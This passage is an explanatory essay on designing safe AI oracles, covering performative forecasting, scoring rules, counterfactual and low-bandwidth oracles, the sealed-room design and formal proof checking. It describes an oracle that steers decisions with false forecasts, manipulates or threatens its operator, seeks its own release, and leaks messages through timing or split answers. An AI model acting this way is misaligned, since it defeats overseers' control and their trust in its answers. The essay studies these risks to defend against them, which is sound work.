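Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asked whether audits could remove the incentive. In one of Chan's models, announcing a forecast moves an event's probability part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. The forecaster earns a strictly proper score, minus an expected audit penalty that grows as the forecast moves away from the original probability. Chan proved that unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%, the honest forecast is never the best one, however large the penalty.

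The reason is that, near the honest forecast, the loss from inaccuracy and the audit penalty both grow with roughly the square of the lie, while the gain from a more predictable event grows in proportion to the lie, so a small enough lie still brings a net gain. In the case with a fixed point of 70% and weak influence, the best forecast was about 77%. A penalty equal to the squared error lowers it to 72.5%, and a penalty ten times larger lowers it to 70.4%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 70%, but it never gets there. The exception is the antibiotic example, at 50%, where a penalty of just over a fifth of the squared error is enough to make honesty best.

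Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audits. The forecaster then gains nothing from making the event more predictable, and avoids the penalty by reporting the original probability. This might work for a human expert whose documents a court can demand, but it is much less convincing for an oracle. The auditor needs some idea of the right probability to punish departures from it, and Chan notes that it is unclear how an audit would penalize an algorithm.

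Chan's standard of honesty can also conflict with accuracy. In a second model, confident forecasts make events less certain, as when supporters of a front-runner stay home on election day. If the front-runner has a 90% chance of winning and a forecaster announces it, the chance falls to about 64%. Chan counts the 90% forecast as honest, even though publishing it makes it wrong by about 26 points.

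Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard instead. They consider worlds in which the response to a forecast is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad family. Leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also a fixed point is zero. For the two to coincide, the gain from shifting the forecast slightly would have to be zero exactly at the fixed point, as it is at 50% in the symmetrical example.

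They also proved that with two possible outcomes, a designer can make the error of the best-scoring forecast as small as desired, provided the designer knows an upper limit on how strongly forecasts can move the outcome. The size of the error depends on how much the forecaster gains from a more predictable event, compared with how sharply the scoring rule penalizes inaccuracy. An exponential rule can make the penalty outweigh the gain at every probability. In the worked example, the score e^(60p) × (Y − p + 1/60) is proper, and the best forecast under it is 52.5%, when the true probability is 51.5%.

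To achieve that precision, the rule has to penalize errors extremely unequally. It penalizes a small error near a probability of two-thirds about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. They point out that a model trained this way might forecast much worse in the regions where the penalties are small.

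The guarantee disappears with three or more outcomes. If the ministry wants separate probabilities for no shortage, a mild one and a severe one, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Forecasts of two outcomes lie along a line, where one steep curve is enough to keep the error small, but forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle. The rule would have to punish errors in every direction sharply relative to how fast its rewards for honest forecasts change, and no surface over the whole triangle can do that. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models with linear responses, so the figure is weak evidence about real forecasts, but errors of that size would matter to a ministry.

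Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, address the source of the problem more directly. An oracle gains by steering because the score includes the unpredictability of the event, so they propose estimating that part and removing it. The oracle then loses only (p − φ(p))². In the worked example, 50% would score 1 and both extremes would score 0.96. The operators see only whether each shortage happened, not φ(p), so they need several outcomes under the same conditions to estimate it. That is feasible for weekly demand at a pharmacy but not for a warning about one particular February. Many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle are also about single events.

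### Forecasting the result of each decision

Some forecasting problems have no correct answer. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. If a wave happens exactly when there is no distancing, a forecast above 50% prevents the wave and a forecast of 50% or less leads to one, so no forecast can be right.

The oracle can avoid this problem by giving conditional forecasts, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Publishing the forecast then doesn't change the outcome of a given decision, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and describes the decision in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how lunch would turn out at each of several restaurants. The forecast could still influence which dish the professor orders, and so change how good the lunch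 is.

Conditional forecasts give the oracle a new way to steer, because it can influence which decision people take. Hudson uses an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), as do Boeken and colleagues, that is easy to adapt to the ministry. Suppose emergency imports would prevent a shortage with probability 50%, and rationing would do so with probability 25%. The official picks whichever has the better forecast. If the oracle is honest, the official chooses imports, and the oracle's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If it claims that imports have only a 20% chance, the official chooses rationing, and the expected score rises to 0.8125. Nobody tests the false claim, because the ministry never orders the imports.

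Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and score each relative to the others. With two predictors, each receives its own accuracy score minus its rival's. If an event becomes easier to predict, both accuracy scores rise by the same amount, so neither predictor gains. The official looks at the most favourable forecast for each decision and chooses the decision whose forecast is best.

Suppose both predictors know the true probabilities. If one understates imports at 20% and the other says 50%, the official still chooses imports. The liar's squared error is 0.09 and the honest predictor's is zero, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both understate imports this way, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth, which leads the official to choose imports. Overstating also fails. If both claim that rationing has a 60% chance, the official chooses it. Either predictor can then win by reporting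 the true 25%, because the other's claim still leads the official to choose rationing.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts, the official takes the best decision and both predictors are honest about it. They have no incentive to be accurate about decisions that the official doesn't take. Hudson also proved that among scoring rules that treat all decisions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee the best decision and honest forecasts about it. An advantage of treating all outcomes alike is that nobody needs to write down which ones are good.

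The main theorem makes demanding assumptions. Both predictors must know the true probabilities. If one knows much more about rationing than the other, it can expect to win whenever the official chooses rationing, so it has a reason to steer the official that way. The predictors must also have no goal other than a high score. Two copies of a model that both favoured rationing could tell the same lie and each score zero, as they would if both were honest. In practice, an official may also find it hard to keep trusting the more hopeful forecast when the two disagree.

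Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, and designed the training so that models could improve their scores by influencing the choice of action. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions that the simulated decision-maker took but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training prevented this. It also reduced steering in models that had already learned it, and one version did so faster than removing the incentive to steer. In that version, the two forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off, so they could disagree. This is some evidence that small differences between the forecasts do not ruin the method, though the disagreement was random and neither predictor had private information to exploit.

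### Choosing among several honest forecasts

Even a perfectly honest oracle may have to choose between answers, because a question can have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and in this example a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once announced.

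The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn 0.91 under the quadratic score, so the score does not favour a sound bank over a failing one. An optimiser that can announce any forecast, honest or not, does more damage. With the response function that Oesterheld and colleagues use, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one happen with probability 94.6%. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between forecast and truth, which would give all three honest forecasts the same score and would not determine which one the system chooses.

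A retrained learner's final forecast depends on its first guess. Retraining leads it to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. The learner has no tendency to favour bank runs, but depositors may still lose their bank because of an unlucky first guess.

Stuart Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* shows how far a fixed point can be from what would have happened without a forecast. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000, but asks the recipient to predict the amount and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is the maximum. The size of the original cheque affects neither result. A learner that began by predicting £1,000,000 would correct itself by £1 at a time until it reached zero in the first case or £2,000,000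 in the second.

Armstrong accepts that real donors are rarely like this, and that self-fulfilling forecasts in politics tend to occur when events are already finely balanced. He expects larger effects when a forecast suggests a new course of action. For example, the owner of a profitable company, told to expect no profit next year, might conclude that disaster was coming and close the business. In a more exotic example, the digits of a profit forecast spell out a hint to build a superintelligence, which then produces exactly that profit.

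One reader objected that a predictor trained on past sequences would never find such forecasts, because its data contains none. Armstrong replied that it might learn to find them gradually, since even ordinary forecasts change behaviour a little. He is right about a system whose training rewards forecasts for coming true after publication. Simply retraining a predictor on new data doesn't push it towards manipulation in this way, although feedback can still lead it to strange forecasts, as in the donor example.

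Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about the same disagreement. An intern worries that a prediction machine will have to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician answers that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what it should have predicted, so it may not settle on any of them. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing something the other traders did not expect. Demski lets none of them be entirely right, which seems fair because each describes a different way of training the machine.

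In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes an oracle that does not choose among self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct. An oracle that announces one of these figures is choosing her company's chances of success, which she did not ask it to do. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a set of probabilities, fixed in advance by a rule. It is the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on the whole set or any part of it.

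For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people respond, the answer becomes an interval between the probability if the oracle declined to answer and the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. In the worked example, if the chance of an antibiotic shortage were 30% with no forecast, the interval would be 30% to 50%. In the bank example, a 20% chance with no forecast would give an interval of 10% to 20%, which leaves out the possibility of a self-fulfilling panic. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every fixed point.

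This removes the choice only if the oracle honestly estimates how people would react to each possible answer. Heitzig acknowledges that proper scoring rules are poorly suited to obtaining forecasts in the form of sets. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) keeps single forecasts but requires each one to remain the predictor's forecast after it accounts for the effect of publishing it. If there are several such fixed points, several answers are still allowed.

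### Language models as forecasters

Language models first learn by predicting human text. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the usual measure of error in this training is equivalent to the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. A prediction cannot change text that already exists, so this stage gives the model no direct reward for steering outcomes.

Later models may train on pages that earlier models wrote, which creates a feedback loop. Hardt treats this as another case of retraining and works out when a steady supply of human text makes the original model's influence fade. In that analysis, each model fits its training text and does not choose its output to influence its successor.

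Rewarding a model when its published forecasts come true would be different, because training would then compare forecasts by scores that include their effects on readers. This is the incentive in the worked example. The theorems show that the incentive exists but not how strongly current models respond to it, and there appear to be no published experiments on whether language models steer real outcomes this way. A developer could avoid the problem by training only on questions that were settled before the model answered them, though Hudson's point about historical data would still apply. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

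## Oracle designs that remove the motive or the means to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this oracle, and another that can give only short answers, for a deliberately pessimistic case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and that release would bring it more reward than anything else it could do. An oracle in that position would always give an answer that leads to its release.

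Nobody knows whether such an answer exists for real operators. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that one does because they can't say how capable future systems or how careful their users will be, and because a design that is safe with the most capable oracle should also be safe with weaker ones. That last inference is mostly right, though a weaker oracle might misunderstand its situation and pursue release even when release would gain it nothing.

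In the pessimistic case, the first three of the four premises fully hold. A designer can then remove the oracle's motive to manipulate by making sure that nothing readers do affects its reward, or remove its means by restricting what its answers can contain.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The bluntest way to remove the motive is to shut the oracle down, unrewarded, before anyone reads its answer. It would gain nothing by persuading people, but it would gain nothing by answering correctly either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" gets round this by hiding a few answers and rewarding only those. At the health ministry it would work like this:

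1. The official asks for the chance of an antibiotic shortage, and the oracle produces a forecast.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast, say with a probability of one in a hundred. Hiding it is an erasure event.
3. If the device hides the forecast, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits to see whether a shortage occurs and scores the forecast.
4. If the device does not hide it, the machine shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then displays the forecast.

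Let F be the quantity in question, here 1 for a shortage and 0 for none, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let I_E be 1 if an erasure event, E, occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score when one occurs. The oracle cannot change the probability of an erasure, so it can only try to score well in the erased cases. Nobody reads o in those cases, so o cannot affect F, and honesty earns the highest expected score. The best answer is o = E(F|E), the expected value of F given an erasure.

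Suppose the chance of a shortage is 30% if nobody hears a forecast. A hidden forecast of 30% then has an expected quadratic score of 0.79, while a hidden forecast of 100% has an expected score of only 0.30. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, and only hidden answers are scored, the expected score per question is 0.0079 for the honest forecast and 0.0030 for the exaggerated one. A message that persuades the official to connect the machine to a network scores nothing when the official reads it and has no effect when it is hidden.

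This works only if published answers earn no reward. Because the ministry hides so few forecasts, an honest one earns very little on average. If release gave the system even a 1% chance of awarding itself full marks later, an answer that got it released would have an expected reward of about 0.0099, which would restore the motive to manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than its reward. Later proposals such as Scientist AI try to address this by training a predictor with no stake in the outcome.

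The scorer has to work without human judgement, so the operators must ask about things it can measure. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the answer is useful only if somebody gives the treatment to patients whenever an erasure occurs and feeds the results to the scorer. Answers can still be as long as the operators like. The ministry could ask for a hundred figures at once and add up the scores.

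It could also ask in which month stocks are most likely to run out, and how likely that is. One suitable rule gives the oracle a score of 2o − o² if it names the right month and −o² if it names the wrong one, where o is the probability it states. If the true probability is q, the oracle does best by stating q, which scores q² on average. A month with a 60% chance then scores 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, so the oracle has a reason to name the most likely month and state its probability honestly.

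### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. They trained a small neural network to forecast each company's profit, using only hidden forecasts. When a forecast was hidden, the company's profit was a fixed number c, which ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. When investors and customers heard a forecast p, their reactions changed the profit to 0.7c + 0.6p.

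The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company with c = 6, the trained oracle says 6. Publication turns the profit into 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast that came true after publication would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives the fixed point 10.5. The same arithmetic applies to the other companies:

| Profit if nobody hears a forecast | Oracle's forecast | Profit after publication | Forecast that would come true |
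|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

Every published forecast is about 23% below the profit that follows. An operator who knew how strongly people react to forecasts could correct for this, and could even work out the fixed point and publish 10.5 instead of 6. People, rather than the oracle, would then decide whether to publish a self-fulfilling forecast.

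The experiment confirms little beyond the arithmetic. A network that can only output one number per company has no means of manipulating anyone, so its good behaviour is not evidence about systems that could manipulate people.

### What hidden answers cost

The counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. A ministry that asked one question a day and hid one answer in a hundred would have fewer than four answers a year to train it on. The ministry could hide more, but it could not use any forecast it hid.

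The counterfactual oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This is useful for warnings, because the official wants to know what will happen if nobody acts so that somebody can act. But if the official wants to know how many doses pharmacies will order after the ministry publishes the forecast, the oracle will predict their orders without it. Even for warnings, the forecast assumes that the ministry asked a question and got no reply. If officials would respond to a blank screen by ordering extra stock to be safe, the forecast will take that order into account.

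The most awkward restriction is a ban on second opinions. Suppose the device hides Oracle A's forecast, and the ministry then asks Oracle B the same question and gets a forecast of 30%. In the earlier example, the chance of a shortage is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the announced probability, so people who read Oracle B's forecast raise the chance to 38%. If Oracle A can predict this, its best forecast is also about 38%, because it is scored on what happens after people read Oracle B's answer. The ministry wanted to know what would happen if nobody read either answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that operators must not repeat a question after an erasure, although they may put different questions to a new oracle as soon as the old one has shut down.

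A laboratory with one sealed machine could enforce this rule. A ministry whose staff can all consult public chatbots would find it much harder to enforce, and people would be most tempted to break it when they most needed the missing answer.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposed a variant that never hides an answer from its users. It keeps two models. One represents the real world, where people read the screen, and the system learns from what happens there. The other is an edited copy in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle picks the answer that would best predict events in the edited copy and displays it in the real world. Because nobody in the copy reads the answer, it can't score better by changing what people do.

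Without Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures, the ministry would no longer lose one forecast in a hundred, but the system would have to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without ever having observed it. Holtman suggests using observations of people who received an answer to an unrelated question instead, since a forecast of wheat prices gives the ministry no more information about antibiotics than a blank screen would. That seems workable for routine questions but less convincing for a rare emergency, when a ministry that had just lost its only forecast might behave quite differently from one that had been asking about wheat.

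Answers from Holtman's variant also become hard to interpret if people in the edited copy turn to another oracle whenever the screen is blank. The design requires a model of the world that engineers can open and edit, but today's language models have no separate part in which somebody could replace the screen with a blank one.

### Ending the reward before the operator leaves

Designers can also weaken the motive by limiting how far into the future the oracle's reward extends. A simple related measure is to reset the oracle after every answer, so that it cannot remember which arguments the official found persuasive earlier. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists resetting among the standard proposals for preventing long social engineering campaigns.

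But the official remembers Monday's answer, and it will influence Tuesday's question. Resetting also wipes the system's memory without changing its values. An oracle that preferred a particular outcome next year could give answers that helped later copies of itself bring it about. The copies would all start from the same state, so they might follow the same plan without communicating. Resetting therefore has to be combined with a reward that stops at the end of the conversation.

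Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, built a design around such a reward. Their system is a reinforcement learner, which means that it learns to choose actions that earn reward. A very capable learner of this kind has an obvious shortcut, which is to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. Cohen and colleagues try to make the shortcut worthless by sealing the operator in with the machine:

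- The computer and the operator share a room with one door. No information can leave while the door is shut.
- The system prints short texts on a screen, and the operator types replies and awards a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
- Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining step pays zero.
- The system chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.

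Suppose the machine could persuade the official to order two million doses or to smuggle out a copy of its program. The official would have to leave the room to do either, and by then the machine would have received all the reward it was trying to increase, so nothing that happened outside could change that reward.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and the system has to learn from experience what its reward is. It might conclude that the reward is the number the operator types or, equally, the number the memory ends up holding. Both theories fit every observation as long as nobody has ever altered the memory. Under the memory theory, the best plan might be to trick the operator into starting a chain of events that leads somebody to overwrite the stored number after the door has opened.

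Their remedy is to make the system favour theories that need little computer memory to work out what happens between an action and its reward. To apply the memory theory, the system must track the outside world while the door is shut. If it assumes that the reward is what the operator types, it can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, which takes less memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the penalty on memory use is severe enough, the system will almost certainly, after some point, never again rely on a theory that gives it a reason to influence the outside world.

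The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. The true description of the world is among the theories that the system considers. (The performance results also need it to consider the true behaviour of the human mentor who guides its exploration.)
2. Any sufficiently accurate theory that gives the system a reason to affect the outside world takes more memory than the true one.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer.
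4. The room does not leak.

To be confident of the assumption about true descriptions, the builders would need to have the system consider something like every world that a computer could simulate, so nobody could run it. Cohen and colleagues call the system "wildly intractable" and offer it as a theoretical starting point. For the assumption about memory, they point to a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is loose support for a claim about theories of the whole world. The proof also doesn't establish when the system becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

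### Manipulation inside the sealed room

Even if every assumption holds, the design removes only the motive to influence events outside the box. The system still has a motive to influence the operator, who gives the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would aim to give convincing answers, and correct ones only to the extent that the operator could recognise them as correct.

Cohen presented the design in a forum discussion, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), where a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that it could reward a harmful answer. If the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment, the system earns more reward by saying no, because a yes would send the operator to hospital and the reward would stop. Cohen conceded that the design can only handle tasks that an operator can grade without leaving the room. Dai also put the chance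 above 90% that, given long enough conversations, the best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something like it, such as persuading the operator to adopt a view of the world that calls for being very generous to the AI.

Cohen answered that this kind of failure is survivable. A cancer researcher could take a proposal out of the room, test it and find that it failed, then go back in better able to judge the next one. The researcher could also ask for the best argument against each proposal. If operators came out hypnotised, the builders could divide the room and have another person watch the operator, whose only power would be to end the episode.

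Dai still worried that an operator who leaves with a harmful but very persuasive idea might spread it, even though the system never aimed at that. And if the builders fix one form of manipulation at a time, they give the system repeated chances to find one that does lasting damage. Cohen thought such damage was unlikely to happen by accident, and he is right that the reward gives the system no reason to aim for it. But an idea that makes an operator devoted to the machine may well be one the operator wants to share, so the outside effects would not be entirely accidental. Neither Dai nor Cohen had any data on how people respond to answers selected this way.

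They also discussed putting two copies of the system in the room with opposite rewards, so that each gains by exposing the other's tricks. One copy might simply warn the operator to stop reading the other's output. Cohen suggested that the operator could obey the warning and then give the copy that issued it a 25% chance of being declared the winner. Dai pointed out that a copy that really was manipulating the operator would then win 75% of the time even after being caught. Cohen fell back on requiring the copies to rebut each other's arguments, which works only if exposing a manipulative argument is easier than making one.

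An earlier idea of Cohen's addresses the motive more directly. After reading the answer, the operator receives a randomly chosen prediction task and must commit to a prediction before leaving. The system's reward depends on the accuracy of that prediction, so misleading the operator would lower it. Cohen saw a flaw in the obvious version. If the tasks asked whether various compounds would have some effect, the oracle could ignore the operator's question and advise predicting failure every time, since most compounds fail. A better scoring rule might help, but Cohen expressed little confidence in the idea as it stood.

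Cohen and colleagues took threats more seriously than flattering answers. The system could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator complied, and it would have no reason to call off the threat because it is indifferent to the outside world. They reply that the system can affect the outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer to an open threat, but it helps less if the system has already told the operator something that will cause harm without the operator realising.

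### Limiting the length of an answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the means of manipulation. The operators write a list of permitted answers, none of which could get the oracle released, and the oracle can only choose from the list. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". More generally, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, but nobody knows how to make that estimate.

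The operators reward the oracle according to how good its choice turns out to be. If it has to say which of five suppliers will deliver an antibiotic soonest, they could give it a reward of 1 for naming the fastest, 0.75 for the next fastest, and so on down to 0 for the slowest. The oracle has too few words available to frighten or flatter the reader or to give a misleading explanation.

The reward must be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the current answer. Otherwise, the oracle could spell out a dangerous message over many questions through individually harmless answers. A yes-or-no oracle that answered one question a day would convey 365 bits in a year, enough for about 45 characters of ordinary text. Operators could also defeat the yes-or-no restriction themselves by asking for a useful program one bit at a time ("Is the first bit a 1?") and assembling the answers into the complete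 program.

Several oracles can create the same problem together. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe options, but together they can produce any of 1,024 messages, and nobody has checked that all of those are safe. If one combination would lead to the release of both oracles, each has a reason to supply its half. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the rest. This is possible only when half an answer can be right or wrong on its own.

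The time an oracle takes to reply can also carry information. If an oracle could choose among 32 distinguishable delays, a five-bit answer would become a ten-bit one. Lampson's programs leaked data by varying their pace in much the same way. Operators can prevent this by releasing every answer after a fixed interval.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle always has readers, so its answers can change the outcome it is predicting. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. Suppose the operators ask which of two suppliers will deliver first, and with no answer from the oracle one would take 10 days and the other 14. If naming the faster supplier brings it extra orders that slow it by two days, it still delivers first, so the question is safe in this respect. If the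 extra orders slowed any named supplier by five days, either answer would be wrong. The faster supplier, if named, would take 15 days against its rival's 14, and the rival, if named, would take 19 days against 10. The operators need some idea of how people will react to an answer before they can tell whether a question is top answer preserving.

The design can handle some questions that are hard to score automatically. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The funder can judge this entirely subjectively. That brings back some of the incentive to please, since the oracle may do best by naming the project whose results will look most impressive. But the oracle can only name a project, and can't write anything to promote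 it.

Finding questions that are both safe and worth asking takes some effort. In July 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, in a contest listed in the forum index *oracle ai*.

An oracle limited to three possible answers could still steer research. Suppose mathematicians ask it whether a particular program ever stops running, and it can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The answer might settle a theorem that leads, years later, to a new source of energy. An oracle that predicted this could speed up the technology by answering truthfully or delay it by saying "undetermined", and the mathematicians could not easily tell a false "undetermined" from an honest one.

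This objection assumes that the oracle can predict the course of science for years and that it prefers one course to another, a preference that an episodic reward is supposed to remove. The objection is stronger when the question is about a large decision. In Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about ever tighter restrictions, one speaker proposes using a few bits of output to learn which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. The other replies that a hostile oracle could use its answer to steer people towards the worse policy. The health official who asks "Imports or rationing?" gives the oracle the same kind of power on a smaller scale. Limiting the length of answers rules out elaborate persuasion, but how much a single bit can change depends on the question.

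### Answers that a machine can check

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so designers can restrict the content of an answer without restricting its length.

The speakers in Yudkowsky's dialogue agree on an arrangement that might be safe. People choose a theorem in advance. The oracle sends a proof to a simple checking program, which outputs 1 if the proof follows from the standard axioms of mathematics and 0 if it doesn't. Then thermite destroys the checker, so the people outside never see the proof. If the checker works and outputs 1, they can believe the theorem even if the oracle's goals are badly wrong. A 0 is less informative, since the theorem may be false or unprovable, or the oracle may have failed to find a proof or chosen not to supply one.

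The sceptical speaker then complains that the system is useless for making AI safe, because the hard part of that research is thinking up the theorems. If the oracle also suggested what to prove, it would regain a rich channel for influencing its readers. The complaint has some merit, but it sets a high standard for usefulness. The other speaker suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and many mathematicians would welcome the answer.

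Sarma and Hay proposed a more practical programme of working on oracles for mathematics alone, because they thought the question-answering products of 2017 were too varied in construction to analyse rigorously. Two kinds of software already came close, though neither was sufficient by itself. Computer algebra systems calculate answers to specific problems, and theorem provers establish general statements step by step from axioms. In one case they describe, researchers linked the two to prove that n⁵ is never greater than 5ⁿ when n is 5 or more. The algebra system expanded the powers, and the theorem prover handled the step from each number to the next.

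The weakness of such a partnership is that algebra systems make mistakes. Asked to integrate xⁿ, one system gives xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is correct unless n is −1, when the formula divides by zero. A system that simplifies a fraction before solving an equation would turn (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 into x − 1 = 0 and report the solution x = 1, where the original fraction is undefined. A student can spot these errors, but Sarma and Hay worried that a more capable AI could exploit similar flaws deep inside a long calculation to mislead its users. The safest remedy they discuss is to build the algebra system inside the theorem prover, so that the prover checks every simplification, but this would mean redoing a large part of several hundred person-years of programming. Another option would be a proof checker for the combined system.

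Language models now write proofs of this kind, at a scale that no person could check by reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits as tightly as possible how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Alpöge published no readable version because written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

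The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches its checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step?

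Computers can largely answer the second and third questions. The question about bugs would matter most with a hostile oracle, which might find a flaw in the kernel more easily than a proof of a hard theorem. People have to answer the question about the formal statement, because no program can determine whether a line of code captures what mathematicians have meant by the Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

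In this case, there are good grounds for confidence because Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement, which they contributed to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. An operator who lets an AI write both the statement and the proof loses that protection, because the AI could prove an easier theorem that looks like the one the operator wanted.

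This kind of mismatch is more likely in engineering, where there is often no agreed statement to start from. Suppose an engineer wants to guarantee that the pressure in a boiler will never exceed a limit, and the formal statement is that the control program never requests a pressure above the limit. The checker can confirm a valid proof of that statement, and the boiler can still explode because a valve sticks. The ministry's question about antibiotics is harder still, because a proof can only show what follows from assumptions about factories and pharmacies, not whether those assumptions are true.

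Alpöge's method was also very different from using a sealed machine that outputs a 0 or a 1. He guided Claude for months, and none of their conversations went through the checker. That hardly affects whether the theorem is true, but it would matter a lot if the concern were Claude's influence on Alpöge. Mathematicians will now spend years studying the code to extract its ideas, and Lean can verify only that the steps are valid.

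Formal proof has nonetheless become a practical safeguard against wrong answers. OpenAI formalized all of its 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one of his results because its check in Lean had not finished. A team that accepted an oracle's answers only after a complete check in Lean would be very hard to deceive about mathematics.

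An AI that only supplies proofs could still influence people through its choice of what to prove. Hundreds of correct theorems can affect which fields grow and which people neglect. Some true theorems are also dangerous. A valid proof that a certain method breaks a widely used code would pass every check, and the harm would depend on who read it and what they did with it.

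## Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke started with an oracle that would seek its own release, and changed its reward so that release gained it nothing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train an oracle that never acquires preferences about the world. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Bengio wrote *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* with fifteen co-authors, including Michael Cohen, who earlier helped design the sealed room with one door. The paper argues for Scientist AI and contrasts it with previous work on oracles, which it describes as attempts to contain a fully formed superintelligence.

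This training is meant to make premise 1 false by giving the predictor no stake in the outcome. Premise 2 would still be true, because a system that forecasts human affairs well must be able to predict how people will respond to its answers.

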